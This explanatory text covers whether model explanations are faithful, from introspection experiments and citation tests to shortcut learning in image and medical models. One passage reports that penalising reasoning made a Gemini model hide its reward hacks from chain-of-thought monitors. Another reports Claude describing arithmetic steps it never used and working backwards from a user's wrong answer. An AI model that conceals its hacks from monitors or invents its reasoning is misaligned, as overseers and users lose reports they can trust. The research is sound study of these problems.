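In the tests so far, even an experimenter who adds a cue doesn't know what else influenced the answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices for reasons the experimenters had set. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character weighs five attributes, for instance floor area and ceiling height, and the experimenters drew each weight at random between −100 and +100. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

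The models learned to choose by the planted weights. The weights that the experimenters inferred from new choices correlated at 0.84 or more with the planted ones. The experimenters then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices, and they could not use common sense to guess the weights, which had been drawn at random.

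| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the experimenters had not planted, before the further training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same preferences, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

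A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 means about 55 per cent. The reports are informative but far from exact. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The improvement on preferences that nobody had planted is the most useful result, because it suggests that the models learned something more general than reciting the planted weights.

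It remains unclear how the models do this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but points out that training may have given the models a stored fact about Macbeth's tastes, which they could retrieve without observing any decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. A report based on a stored fact can still be accurate, which limits how much this matters for faithfulness. But the fact could become outdated if later training changed the models' choices without updating it, and it wouldn't reveal an unusual influence on a particular decision.

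In a follow-up study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for signs of introspection inside the network. They found that long training on choices alone can produce accurate reports, and that the learned preferences move to earlier layers during training. They suggest that the parts of the network that produce words can then use these preferences. In models with accurate reports, choosing and reporting also relied on more similar internal components. If this holds outside their restricted setting, researchers could check whether a report is likely to be faithful without knowing the right answer.

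### How training changes the text

Plunkett and colleagues rewarded accurate reports. Training that penalises what a model writes can instead make its reports less accurate, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

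According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might therefore have concluded that the model was cheating less.

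If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but a monitor that relied on those mentions would have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start.

Training probably has this effect because it makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, and under this penalty an unmentioned shortcut scores better than a mentioned one. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their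 reasoning.

Traces may become less informative for other reasons. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its traces, compared with earlier models. OpenAI also reports that this model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. A trace is less likely to show how a model reached its answer if the model didn't need the trace to reach it. Google describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" than monitoring its earlier models, though it still finds the traces legible and informative.

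Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves agree with their behaviour. This is safer in principle than penalising certain words, because the score depends on whether the description is true. But developers can only reward agreement they can check. Zaman and Srivastava warn that a model trained to mention artificial hints may learn only to mention those hints, without reporting more of the influences that matter in practice.

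### Citations as explanations

When a language model answers from a set of documents, it often cites a passage for each claim. A citation may mean only that the passage supports the claim, although readers naturally assume that the model made the claim because it had read the passage. The model could have produced the claim from memory and then found a passage to match. The same difference exists between supporting and influential training examples, but here the documents are in the input.

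To find out whether a model used the passage it cites, experimenters have to change the input. Checking whether the passage entails the claim isn't enough, because the passage entails it whether or not the model used it. Suppose a model has the notice about the Sydney Harbour Bridge among its documents, answers that the bridge opened in 1932, and cites the notice. The simplest test is to remove only the notice and ask again. If the model no longer gives the date, it needed the notice.

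If the model still answers 1932 without the notice, it may have ignored the notice all along, or it may have used the notice when it was there and its memory when it was not. Changing the date in the notice to 1934 helps distinguish these cases.

| Notice removed | Date in the notice changed to 1934 | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No date, or a wrong one | Answers 1934 | The model relied on the notice |
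| Still answers 1932 | Answers 1934 | Either source is enough, but the notice takes priority |
| Still answers 1932 | Answers 1932 and cites the notice | The model relied on memory, and the citation explains nothing |

In the bottom row, the original citation supported the model's answer but did not faithfully explain how the model reached it. With the altered notice, the citation is wrong because the cited passage contradicts the answer.

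Both tests have weaknesses that also affect other kinds of evidence. The experimenter has to remove every copy of the date. If the bridge is well covered in the training data, a model might not answer "1934" even though it would have used the notice for a more obscure bridge. Since models can give different answers to the same question, one run with the passage and one without are not enough to measure the difference the passage makes.

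A model can answer from memory even when the evidence seems to be in the documents. In the paired questions of Zhang, Peng and colleagues, every model sometimes answered correctly without the decisive evidence. Those experiments didn't examine citations, but if the evidence had been present, a citation to it would have looked like a good explanation of the answer.

Someone who only wants to verify a date can read the cited passage without knowing whether the model used it to produce the answer. Whether the model used it matters more to a company whose staff ask a model about the company's travel policy. If the model answers from the policy document, its answers will change when the company updates the policy, but if it answers from memory, it may keep giving the old limit on hotel prices while linking to the new document.

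## How accurate answers and faithful explanations come apart

An answer is accurate if it matches the facts, and an explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced the answer. Neither property implies the other. A model can reach a correct answer for a reason that no expert would accept, and a faithful explanation can describe how it reached a wrong one. The table gives an example of each combination.

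| | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | An image model labels a photograph "horse" because of a tag in the corner | A language model adds 36 and 59 correctly but describes a method it did not use |
| Wrong answer | A medical model rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients rarely died in its training data | A language model gets a cosine wrong and shows steps that it derived from the user's mistaken answer |

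### Right answers for bad reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how Hans had learned to read the faces of the people asking, and could not answer without seeing them. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for models that rely on an unintended cue. One of the best-known cases involves pictures of horses.

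Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well in the standard accuracy test. To explain single predictions, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels as scores. The neural network's highest scores fell on the horse and rider, but the older model's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

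This watermark came with the data, unlike those that experimenters plant, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had to test whether it affected the models' predictions. When they cut it out of horse pictures, the older model's "horse" output dropped sharply, but the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its label from "car" to "horse". Explaining the older model's "horse" label by pointing to the watermark is therefore faithful for both the horse pictures and the Ferrari, even though the label is wrong for the Ferrari. The accuracy test could not reveal that the older model relied on the watermark because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same watermarks.

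The same thing can happen in medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to find out how they did it. Many of the earlier studies took positive and negative images from different sources. In the dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. A model could therefore predict the label from anything that differed between the two sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side.

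They also built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, trained a model on each dataset and tested each model on both. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random infected patient higher than a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the original sources, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset, a loss of roughly half the models' advantage over chance. Nine other model designs also did much worse on outside images.

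Saliency maps suggested why, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also the side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. DeGrave and colleagues compare this result with *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. They report that this study found models can detect pneumonia from differences in the text on the images.

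Testing a model at a new hospital will not expose every shortcut. At any hospital, networks can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. If one of these is linked to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that relies on it will still look accurate. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

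### A true explanation of a dangerous prediction

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system produced readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

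Suppose 5 per cent of patients with asthma die when they go to intensive care, and 20 per cent would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a risk of 5 per cent. This is correct for a patient who will get the usual care, but dangerously low for deciding whether to send the patient home. More testing on the same records would not reveal the error, because hardly any patients with asthma in the records went without intensive care.

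Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again when they fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. It computes

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a table for a pair of features. The model used only ten pairs, so people could inspect every term. For instance, an asthma term of −0.3 would lower a patient's predicted risk from 11 per cent to about 8 per cent. An explanation that lists the terms is faithful by construction, because the model computes its prediction only from their sum.

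Whether the prediction counts as wrong depends on what it is used for. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under existing care, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments. The explanation is equally faithful for both uses, since asthma lowers the model's prediction either way.

Because the explanation was faithful, doctors could recognise the mistake and fix it by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. The 1990s project could not inspect and edit its neural networks this way. On one dataset, a network had reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. The project still chose logistic regression because, although it could have corrected the network for asthma, nobody could tell what else the network had learned. That caution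 now looks justified. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the newer model also gave lower risks to patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the old network had learned this too, but the rule-based system had not, so they had no warning of it.

The readable model was also slightly more accurate on these records, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. These figures do not measure the asthma problem, because a model that made the correct prediction for untreated patients would have scored worse.

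### Invented explanations of right and wrong answers

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. These steps are valid and justify the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that ran in parallel when a model added two numbers. One estimated the total as near 92. The other worked out that the last digit had to be 5 because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. The model's explanation of its answer did not describe these calculations, although the researchers found the same two when they traced the answer again in the conversation where the model gave that explanation.

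Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation doesn't match its calculation because it learns to explain addition and to do it separately. It learns the explanation from text in which people describe the school method, but that text doesn't show how to add inside a network, so the model develops its own method during training. If this is right, learning to write better explanations would not necessarily make them more faithful. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so there could still be a carrying step elsewhere. Even then, the explanation would leave out the two calculations that the researchers found.

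In another experiment, the model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it cannot do reliably without a calculator. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, which is wrong. The model then gave the cosine as about 0.8, which leads to 4, but the true value is about 0.76. Tracing showed that the model had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps changed to lead to the new one.

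The model's written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but it actually worked backwards from the answer. A reader using the steps to check the figure of 4 would mistake them for independent confirmation, when they only repeat the same error. Anthropic warns that such reasoning "can be very convincing", although this experiment did not measure how many people it convinces. In the two studies cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues, people often found a model's explanation persuasive when its answer was wrong, which suggests that the danger is real. Anyone with a calculator could find the error in the cosine, but the danger is greatest when the reader has no other way to check the answer, as may be the case for a patient given a diagnosis.

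### Whether a simple stand-in can explain a complex model

Doctors could read the asthma term because the model was simple. When a model is too complex to read, people often fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs and read that instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is unsafe for decisions such as bail and parole. A surrogate that always matched the original could replace it, so one that is needed only to explain the original must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and its users may not know which cases those are.

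Rudin also argues that a surrogate can give the right output for the wrong reason. Models that predict whether a person will be arrested again usually depend on age and criminal history but not explicitly on race. In American data, both are correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model fairly well with a rule based on race, which would give a defendant the false explanation that race was the reason for the prediction.

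Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to assess defendants. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so the linear model may have attributed to race effects of age that it could not represent. Rudin claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. The company keeps the model secret, so outsiders cannot check this by inspecting it.

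This second argument is stronger, and it shows that the first argument's figure of 10 per cent understates how unfaithful surrogates can be. Suppose two columns of a table always agree, and the model uses only the first while the surrogate uses only the second. The surrogate will match every output of the model, but all its explanations will be based on the wrong column.

Rudin's remedy is to use a readable model from the start. Three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Having so many inputs also makes data-entry errors likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

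An explanation can leave out detail and still be true, so the claim that every explanation must be wrong goes too far. Many methods also don't use a surrogate. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values, for example, give a score of zero to a column the model doesn't use, so they would not make the mistake about race that Rudin describes. Surrogates can still be useful as what Rudin proposes calling "summaries of predictions". A summary showing that a model's scores differ by race could matter to a court, whichever columns produced the difference.

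Haufe and colleagues object to the remedy because readable models share a weakness with the explanation methods that Rudin criticises. Even the best possible linear model can give a large weight to a suppressor variable, and readers can misinterpret that weight just as they misinterpret a feature score. Readers who could see every term in the model also needed medical knowledge to recognise that intensive care explained the low risk for patients with asthma.

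People can misunderstand an explanation even when it is built into the model. Jacovi and Goldberg consider models in which a selector passes a few highlighted words to a predictor. They imagine a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector might classify the review as negative because it mentions Iran, and then highlight only "disappointed", which effectively determines the predictor's label. The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received, but not that the selector had already classified the review based on the mention of Iran.

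Rudin's advice to use readable models is still sound where they are as accurate as complex ones. Rudin says this is common for tables with meaningful columns. A lender with such a model could give applicants its real reasons and avoid disputes about how much each feature contributed. The advice helps much less with large language models, because no short list of rules can do what they do.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

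Lapuschkin and colleagues used feature scores to find the tag on the horse pictures, so such scores can expose a model's bad reasons. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether this works for people who do not know what to look for. They trained flawed models by adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding this signal to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them into the class trained with the signal, and as sound if every signal moved fewer than 10 per cent.

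They first compared each explanation with an ideal one that highlighted only the signal, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On images with the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for the flawed models, depending on the task, and between 0.41 and 0.81 for sound models that ignored the tag. On photographs of dogs, the gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone looking for it.

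The second part of the study involved 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group saw SmoothGrad scores, another saw influential training images, and a third saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a class. A control group saw only the model's predictions. Adebayo and colleagues also split the participants randomly into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

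| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because people never clearly rejected the flawed model. With a warning, only those who saw TCAV results clearly rejected it, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspicious concept in advance.

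The medians are a little more encouraging than this conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model one point below the sound one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. That difference could be enough to make a team look again, if not reject the model. But it may also be chance, since people who received the warning but no explanation rated the flawed model one point higher, although they had nothing that could have revealed the flaw. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both models, so they seem to have made people more doubtful without making them better at telling the two apart.

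Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and others, in which feature scores helped people with image tasks no more than similar training images did. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much explanations of flawed and sound models differ, and argues that some methods may detect unknown signals. Both findings can be true, because people may not notice a difference that a program can measure. All these studies concern image classifiers, and people may respond differently to a language model's fluent account of its own answer.

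The researchers who did find unknown flaws used explanations more systematically than the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study could. DeGrave notes that the developers of the COVID-19 models had published only one to three saliency maps each, too few to show a pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead used a program to group similar-looking explanations across a whole dataset. For the older model's horse pictures, it found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, the source tag in upright photographs, and the source tag in wide photographs.

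The program also found a flaw in the neural network that had correctly ignored the tag. The network needs square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the edges of those that weren't square. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, continued from the sky, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. People had missed this when they inspected the explanations for all 20 classes by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed the padding, and the network's output changed strongly.
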